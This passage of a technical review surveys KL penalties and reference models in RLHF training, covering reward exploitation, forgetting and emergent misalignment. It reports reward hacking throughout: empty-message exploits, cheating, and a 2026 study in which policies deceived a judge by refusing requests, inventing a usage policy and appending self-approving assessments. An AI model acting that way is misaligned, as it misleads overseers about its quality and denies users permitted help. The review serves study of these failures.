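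In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only mediocre responses, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, and those errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the selected scores rise, the average true value of the selected responses falls back to zero.

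Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous.

They then searched for token strings that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and gain only 0.026 in average score. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so an exploit that gains as much score with less KL divergence could still exist.

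The theorem shows that harmful policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when a controller holds the KL divergence at a target, because the policy can still raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents unlimited gains of this kind, but it can misrepresent the goal, as it would for a stock-trading system whose results depend on rare large gains and losses.

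### When the reference model is only an imitation

The penalty is only as safe as the reference model, which imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its training text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the reference model but far from the people that model imitates. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. A policy identical to the reference model then has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite divergence from the people.

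Their main theorem concerns an idealised reference model based on Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might explain the data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. For every program that imitates people, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. Data from before the event fit both programs equally well.

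If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight, so after the event the reference model gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least roughly one in a million. A policy can switch to that behaviour with a total KL divergence from the reference model of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before become rarer only extremely slowly.

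Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and real language models only loosely resemble it. The theorem also matters only if a policy is capable enough to find a nearly optimal strategy and that strategy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral without further training played the student. The policy received reward when a classifier rated the sentiment of the student's replies as positive.

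A fixed penalty was hard to tune. Either it had no effect once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, or the policy never learned such a strategy. The experiments instead used a policy designed so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference model, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the classifier gave each of these replies a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many fit in the conversation. The policy used much of the allowed divergence in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the reference model also gave further ones a high probability, so continuing to send them added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same strategy but could not adopt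 it fully. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

A divergence budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, because a small divergence per token can still allow a complete change of behaviour over a long text. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget, silent turns became more frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower.

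The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 nats, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It shows that a policy can switch to simple behaviour that people rarely show while staying close to the reference model, but it does not confirm the theoretical claim that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the model would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this reference model must be at least as close to how the people behave. No one yet has a practical way to build such a model for language.

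### A heavier penalty on unlikely text

Another proposal keeps the ordinary reference model and changes the measure of distance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ( π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 )

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio minus 1. If the policy makes a response 50 times as likely as the reference does, that response counts as 3.9 in the KL average and 49 in the χ² average.

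Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, on text from the reference model. They say reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy has a lower average true reward than the reference model. Measuring each reward in its standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) ]

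The policy cannot be reward hacking if its proxy gain is larger than the square-root term. In the earlier example of Plain, Good and Exploit, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.47. The table applies the bound to π* at three values of β and converts the result back to the original units.

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Lower bound on change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
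| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.017 | +0.022 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.76 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 24.3 | −0.62 | −0.51 |

At β = 5, the bound guarantees a small improvement even though the reward model's score for Exploit is badly wrong. At β = 2, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, and the true value falls slightly. To calculate the bound, a developer must estimate ρ, which requires some true judgements of the reference model's responses.

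A χ² penalty also limits exploitation of many heavy-tailed errors. The gain in average score is at most the standard deviation of scores under the reference model times the square root of the χ² divergence, so if that standard deviation is finite, a small divergence means a small gain. Across the heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0045 nats, while χ² rises from about 10⁴ to 10¹⁶.

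In practice, the advantage over KL was small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a small reward model and measured true reward with a larger one. They ran five random seeds for each setting and reported the median for the best penalty weight.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no further training | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
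| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse in true reward and improved on the reference model. Their results differ by 0.13, about half the spread across the KL runs, although the χ² results varied less. The comparison includes no unpenalised run that stopped early, so it is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding.

The gap was larger in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, even the best KL penalty on individual actions gave no improvement over the starting policy. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both the policy's actions and the states it reached worked much better.

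For a single chatbot response, the two approaches are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools. Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL divergence between states, so comparing states without replacing KL would not remove that weakness.

### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments give mixed results, but they do not overturn the view that the standard penalty is an unreliable defence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to Gao and colleagues'. It used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When policies trained against small judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the scores they received from those judges rose, while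 their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. These runs had no KL penalty, which the researchers left out by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

Policies trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from the gold judge, but some had learned to deceive it. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then added an assessment saying the refusal was appropriate. One such policy, trained from an 8B Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high score from a stronger model is therefore weak evidence of true quality, which is also a reason to be cautious about other experiments that rely on gold models.

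*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much better result for a related training method, PPR, which includes a reverse-KL term. Models exploited the reward in 42% to 55% of cases without this term. Adding it cut the rate to at most 0.7% at every weight from 0.01 to 1, except on a prompt labelled "Pro-hack", where the rate was 7.6% at the lowest weight. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. The paper treats the standard, built-in KL penalty as a separate baseline, so this result does not show that the standard penalty would work as well.

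*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes regularising gradients to reduce reward hacking.

The penalty can preserve exploitation that training would otherwise reduce. If honest solutions and successful cheats earn the same reward, π* keeps the reference model's ratio of cheats to honest solutions at any β. In one set of experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made cheating less common than this ratio would predict. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another set, cheating rose from 5% to 100% during training, so a pull towards the starting model would have been useful. The penalty's effect on cheating depends on whether the reference model cheats less than the policy that training would produce without the penalty.

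## Keeping earlier abilities while learning from reward

Training a model on one set of prompts also changes its behaviour on others, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when this damages an ability the model already had. For example, a model that learns to write better summaries may get worse at translating French. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was not designed to measure such losses, although developers often expect the reference model to prevent them as well as the exploitation of reward errors.

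### What the penalty leaves out

The objective J averages both the reward and the KL divergence over the training prompts. Suppose none of those prompts involve French, and two policies give identical probabilities on all of them, but one still translates French well and the other answers French prompts with nonsense. Both policies have the same J at every β. Any protection for abilities that the training prompts don't exercise comes from using the same weights for all prompts. An update that barely changes the policy on training prompts may also barely change it on others, but the objective doesn't require this.

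Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive what a penalty would need to measure. If rewards on an earlier task span a range B and responses have at most H tokens, then

loss of average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here D is the average divergence per token, KL(π_old, π), measured on the old policy's responses to the earlier task's prompts. With B = 1 and H = 100, the loss is at most 0.07 when D is 0.0001 nats. When D is 0.02 nats, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The usual penalty measures divergence on the current task's prompts, so it is a poor guide to D unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

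### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

InstructGPT's training included a penalty at every token, but the model still lost abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found these losses on public benchmarks and called them an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
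| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows their remedy. Alongside the PPO updates, they kept training the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text, by adding this term to the objective:

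γ × E[ln π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. In tests on the 1.3B model, values of γ of 20 or more recovered the lost performance, and 27.8 worked well at every model size. The reward model's scores fell somewhat as γ rose, but labellers' ratings hardly changed.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its default, with γ set to zero and the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model. The 1.3B model's regressions on DROP and SQuAD remained, and its reward dropped sharply. Supervised fine-tuning can itself cause regressions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175B SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP, against GPT-3's 27.5. Penalizing the policy for diverging from such a model would help preserve those regressions. GPT-3 still had the abilities, but using it as the reference did not restore them, because the penalty compared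 the policy with it only on customers' prompts.

The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining mix. Labellers' ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. The mix can also bring back behaviour that developers want to remove. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3B PPO model answered truthfully 55% of the time without the mix and 30% with it, slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. For the 175B model, adding the mix lowered the score by only about 4 points.

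Replay means training on old data alongside new data. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to models that handle images and text. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning rewards, its performance on a perception task fell by 7%. When they replayed general data and gave more weight to objectives that were still improving or unstable, its performance was 2% higher than the starting model's.

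Replay and a reference model can also work together. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trains a tiny transformer on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. With ordinary training, the model forgets the earlier tasks as it learns each new one. A KL term measured on replayed examples reduced forgetting the most, and next-token training on the same examples reduced it almost as much. The examples need not come from the original data. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, so the copy supplied both the text and the probabilities to match.

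### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In later experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning often lost little of their earlier ability, even without replay or a penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared dozens of settings of SFT with dozens of settings of reinforcement learning, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense and programming, among other subjects. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier performance. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with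 large losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, they used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, counting any label with the right parity as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

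Across training methods, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. In a classifier, a quadratic curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models it explained 71%, though people often quote the 96% figure for them. The divergence is KL(π_0, π), with the starting model π_0 first, whereas the RLHF penalty puts the policy π first. The penalty's order predicted forgetting almost as well in the classifier, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

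Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether SFT would forget less if its labels kept the classifier close to its starting point. They calculated the correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the divergence directly. The experiment doesn't explain why a larger shift on digits should damage performance on clothing, and they acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown.

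### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on responses from the current policy (on-policy data) and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Uses wrong answers | Uses only correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
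| Fixed data | SimPO | SFT |

Models trained with either on-policy method forgot little and stayed close to the starting model. SimPO, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers, gave results similar to SFT. The difference therefore came from on-policy data rather than from learning from wrong answers.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why. With rewards of 1 and 0, and under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π, π_0). This policy is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. In the earlier example, where the common correct answer has probability 0.18 and the rare one 0.02, it keeps their 9:1 ratio and has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61 nats. SFT on demonstrations that all use the rare answer would move the policy 3.91 nats from π_0.

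The theorem assumes that each round fits the correct samples almost completely. Ordinary gradient steps can instead eliminate the rare answer, yet a policy that always gives the common answer is still only 1.71 nats from the starting policy. Training on the policy's own samples can therefore reduce diversity without moving the policy far.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then measured the average drop across the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. SFT used answers from a 70B Llama model. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

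| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

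These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β set to 0.05. Setting β to zero gave a similar balance of gains and drops, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. So in most of these experiments, something other than the reference model preserved the earlier abilities.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. In principle, these samples come from the distribution that the theorem identifies as closest. Yet when a 1B Llama model trained on them for MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL divergence reached 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. Repeated training on a fixed set of samples can probably move the model well past even a nearby target. Generating new samples before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, so the data did not have to be fully on-policy.

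### Where the explanation weakens

KL divergence predicts forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation was 0.52. The 1B Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while a 1.5B Qwen model trained on its own correct MMLU answers had a divergence of only 3.0 and lost 14 points. The divergence alone is therefore not enough to estimate forgetting when the models and tasks differ. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3B model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

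Part of the advantage may also come from the size of the updates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. With the forward KL, lowering the learning rate prevented most of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy on the target task. At equal learning rates, students trained on fixed data usually forgot slightly less than those trained on their own samples. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting but also its gains. Distillation gives the student a full set of probabilities at each token, which may explain the difference.

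On-policy training can also end far from its starting point. The nearest policy that always succeeds is 1.6 nats away if the starting model succeeds 20% of the time, and 6.9 nats away if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as they moved the new task further from what the model could already do.

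Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests understated forgetting because some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, which its pretraining may have covered. They trained vision-language models on five datasets from 2025 in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot earlier tasks during reinforcement learning. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn. Their method, which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, consistently reduced forgetting without using old data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained with GRPO can lose earlier successes even within a single task, and that replaying successful answers helps retain them.

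The argument is weaker still when the reward comes from a learned model. The theorem assumes that every correct answer earns the same reward, so a policy that is always correct cannot earn more. A learned score can keep rising as the text gets stranger. This happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without a penalty, even though the policy trained only on its own samples. InstructGPT's regressions also occurred during on-policy training. The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves abilities without a penalty comes mainly from fairly short runs with verifiable rewards.

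### A reference penalty against emergent misalignment

In some cases, a penalty measured only on training prompts also protects behaviour elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests ways for a company that sells fine-tuning to prevent this, including adding a KL penalty to SFT with the original, safe model as the reference.

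They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini then judged the model's replies to general questions and to new questions from the same field. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies, with one training run per setting.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
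| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92%. Some of that reduction came from the model learning less, since misalignment in the trained field also fell, by 31% to 62%. Learning less is good when the training data are harmful, but the penalty limits harmful and useful changes alike.

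To measure how much the penalty hinders learning, Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary SFT solved 30% to 38% of them, while SFT with the penalty solved at most 1%. The penalty did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, where accuracy was 45% with it and 42% without. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a β of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, still far above the starting model's 66.3%. The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little more training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

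Replay again offered a better balance. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in safe examples, equal to 5% of the training data, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average, without impairing learning in the trained field or on the altered algebra. However, 11% to 15% of the answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less with the KL penalty.

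## Frozen, updated and reset reference models

The penalties described so far mostly use a reference model that never changes. Some developers update it during training so that the policy can keep improving. If they update it often enough, the penalty still limits how fast the policy drifts, but no longer limits how far it drifts in total.

### What a frozen reference provides

With a frozen reference, drift is always measured from the same policy, so a divergence of 10 nats means the same thing at step 100 as at step 10,000. Runs with the same reference and prompts are also easy to compare. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they plotted true quality against divergence from the initial policy. Freezing the reference also fixes the target policy π*, so longer training can bring the policy closer to π* but cannot change π* itself.

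This becomes a disadvantage when the best responses are very rare under the reference model. Suppose a correct solution gets a reward of 1, anything else gets 0, and the reference model finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always finds one is at least ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats from the reference model. With β at 0.2, the penalty is at least 1.84, which is more than the reward. The optimal policy succeeds only 1.5% of the time, however long training lasts. A smaller β would allow a better policy, but it would also weaken the penalty from the start of training.

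### The effect of repeated replacement

Suppose instead that a developer trains the policy to its optimum, makes it the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and β. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling to a total of 1", the formula for π* gives

π_1 ∝ π_0 × exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 × exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 × exp(2r/β)

π_n ∝ π_0 × exp(n × r/β)

After n rounds, the target is the same as for a single run with the original reference and β divided by n. In the example, the success rate rises from 1.5% after one round to 69% after two and 99.7% after three.

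Replacing the reference model also amplifies mistakes in the reward. The next table reuses the example of Plain, Good and Exploit, where the reward model wrongly scores Exploit highest. It starts from β = 5, which is safe with a frozen reference.

| Rounds | Equivalent β with the original reference | Probability of Exploit | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Average true value |
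|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.67 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.48 | −0.98 |

In each of the ten rounds, the policy moves at most about 0.1 nats from that round's reference, and the ten divergences add up to only 0.46 nats. The policy still ends 4.48 nats from the original model and almost always produces the bad answer. A developer who updates the reference therefore also needs to keep measuring divergence from the original model.

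*Advantage-weighted regression*, an older method, makes this replacement in every round. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) explains that the method uses the previous round's policy instead of the initial one so that it can estimate the target from responses that policy has just generated. With ordinary gradient updates, replacing the reference before every update would remove the penalty, because the policy and the reference would be identical at that moment. The divergence would be at its minimum, so its gradient would be zero.

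If every round reached its optimum with the same reward, updating the reference between rounds would give the same final policy as freezing it and using a smaller β. Updating can therefore help only if the reward changes between rounds, or if moving in stages makes training more stable or efficient. A fair test has to compare updated references with frozen ones at smaller values of β.

### New rounds and resets

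The reward changes when developers collect new human judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained the 7B model Alpaca in three rounds. In each round they collected comparisons of the current model's responses, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, and used reinforcement learning to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful. The experiments compared ways of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, but not different choices of reference model.

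If a developer uses each round's starting policy as the reference for that round, the final target is proportional to π_0 × exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)/β). A mistake in one reward model then counts only once, though a mistake they all share still accumulates. Each new reward model is also trained on text similar to what the new reference produces, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that reference.

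With a verifiable reward, there may be no new judgements to mark the start of a round, so developers have to choose when to reset the reference. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5B reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so the policy changed less and less. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's running averages.

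The first run ended with a sharp drop on programming problems. After a reset, training with the same settings improved the validation scores again. Later runs included other changes, such as new data, a penalty for answers that didn't end properly, more responses per prompt and a longer context. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested format.

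The first reset is the clearest evidence because it changed only the reference and the optimiser. But none of the reported ablations separates the effects of those two changes or tests a smaller β with the original reference.

β was already only 0.0001, which makes it surprising that the penalty could dominate. The choice of estimator may explain this. The NVIDIA team put k3 in the loss, and k3's gradient grows without limit as a token's probability falls below the reference's. For a token cut from 0.1 to one in a million, the multiplier is about −100,000, or −10 after multiplying by β, which is larger than most advantages. The policy rarely draws such a token, but a batch of 4,096 long responses can contain millions of tokens. Resetting the reference returns every ratio to 1.

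### A moving average as the reference

A reference can also follow the policy gradually. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, set each of its weights after every update to

new reference weight = (1 − μ) × old reference weight + μ × policy weight

This is an exponential moving average. With μ = 0.01, the reference takes about 69 updates to absorb half of a change in the policy.

*EMA Policy Gradient* analyses how a moving-average reference affects training when the reward pushes the weights steadily in one direction. With a frozen reference, the policy stops where the penalty balances the push. With a moving average, it settles at a constant speed, equal to μ / (μ + s) times its speed without a penalty. Here μ is the fraction of the gap to the policy that the reference closes at each step, and s is the learning rate times the penalty coefficient β times a measure of how strongly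 the policy's probabilities respond to a change in that direction. If μ and s are both 0.01, the penalty halves the speed. If μ is 1 and s is still 0.01, the penalty slows the policy by only about 1%.

In the same analysis, the policy starts to oscillate around its path when s exceeds 1 − μ, and training becomes unstable when s exceeds 2 − μ. For μ = 0.01, the instability limit is 1.99, compared with 2 for a frozen reference, so training with a slow-moving average as the reference is almost as stable.

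Ramé and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B, a Google model, with a learned reward model. With the frozen SFT model as the reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β at 0.1 and at −0.46 with β at 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 updates and they stopped the run. A moving-average reference with β at 0.1 matched the β = 0.01 run at low divergence and then reached higher rewards. They measured divergence from the SFT model in every run, so the divergence figures are comparable.

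Those rewards came from the same reward model that trained the policy. Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can earn a higher proxy score at the same divergence without being any better. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only near the SFT model. They also ran side-by-side comparisons with three Mistral models, in which positive scores mean that judges favoured the Gemma policy.

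| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's existing release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving-average reference only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Full WARP method, third iteration | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The moving average alone only matched the existing release. The full method also merges the weights of separately trained policies and repeats the process. Two further iterations brought no improvement.

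*EMA Policy Gradient* provides a cleaner test by training Qwen2.5-3B to use a search engine to answer questions with verifiable answers. Replacing GRPO's frozen reference with a moving average raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding a better KL estimator raised it to about 42%, so the choice of estimator mattered more than the moving reference. With that estimator, moving the reference 1% of the way towards the policy every ten updates worked best, beating a frozen reference.

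In the same test, WARP reached only 10.6%. *EMA Policy Gradient* attributes this to WARP putting its penalty in the reward instead of the loss. That explanation is doubtful, because WARP differs from GRPO in other ways, and Shah and colleagues got better results with the penalty in the reward than with GRPO's version.

A moving-average reference needs no more memory than a frozen one, since the program already stores a reference model. But switching off a low-rank adapter no longer recovers the reference, because that restores the starting model rather than the average.

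### Pulling the policy back

Some methods reset the policy instead of the reference model. Elastic Reset keeps a moving average of the policy but does not use it as the reference. It periodically replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the initial model. This undoes some of the policy's recent drift, and the policy recovers its reward quickly because the average keeps part of what it learned. In experiments that included a question-answering chatbot based on a 7B LLaMA model, this gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

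The last stage of WARP has a similar effect. After merging its trained policies, WARP moves only 30% of the way from the iteration's starting weights to the merged weights, and starts the next iteration from the result. Ramé and colleagues found that this reduced the divergence proportionally more than it reduced the reward. Both methods bring the policy itself closer to an earlier model, unlike an update to the reference.

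### Updates in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the reference model's probabilities enter the loss directly. A preference pair has less effect on training once the policy favours the better response by much more than the reference does. The probabilities of both responses often fall during training, so text outside the dataset becomes more likely. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspected that this is hard to reverse because each pair's effect shrinks. Replacing the reference with the current policy restores that effect.

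TR-DPO updates the reference model either softly, with a moving average, or hard, by copying the policy at fixed intervals. In one test, GPT-4 compared 500 summaries of Reddit posts from a 2.8B model trained with TR-DPO with those from ordinary DPO.

| Reference update | TR-DPO preferred (%) | Tie (%) | DPO preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, μ = 0.1 | 41.2 | 10.2 | 48.6 |
| Soft, μ = 0.6 | 46.6 | 12.2 | 41.2 |
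| Soft, μ = 0.8 | 19.0 | 5.6 | 75.4 |
| Hard, every 64 steps | 30.4 | 10.0 | 59.6 |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 47.4 | 10.6 | 42.0 |

The best settings gave a modest advantage and updating too fast was clearly harmful, but the right speed depends on the task and model. For Llama 3 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues got good results with either μ = 0.8 or a copy every 32 steps. After correcting for response length, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 18.2% to over 27%. When training started from the already fine-tuned Instruct version, the win rate rose less, from 40.3% to about 43%. The 18.2% and 40.3% figures are for ordinary DPO and came from an earlier paper with the same set-up.

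The comparison also covered smaller values of β. At low divergence from the original model, updated and frozen references gave responses of similar quality. As β fell and divergence grew, quality declined sooner with ordinary DPO and reached a higher peak with TR-DPO. Lowering β therefore did not adequately replace updating the reference. This result comes from one 2.8B model, with GPT-4 scoring its answers to 150 provocative prompts.

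Updating the reference also removes one of DPO's practical advantages. A program can no longer compute all the reference probabilities before training, because they change with every update.

### Penalising step size and total drift together

A frozen reference limits total drift, and the latest policy used as a reference limits each step. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use both. Their objective is

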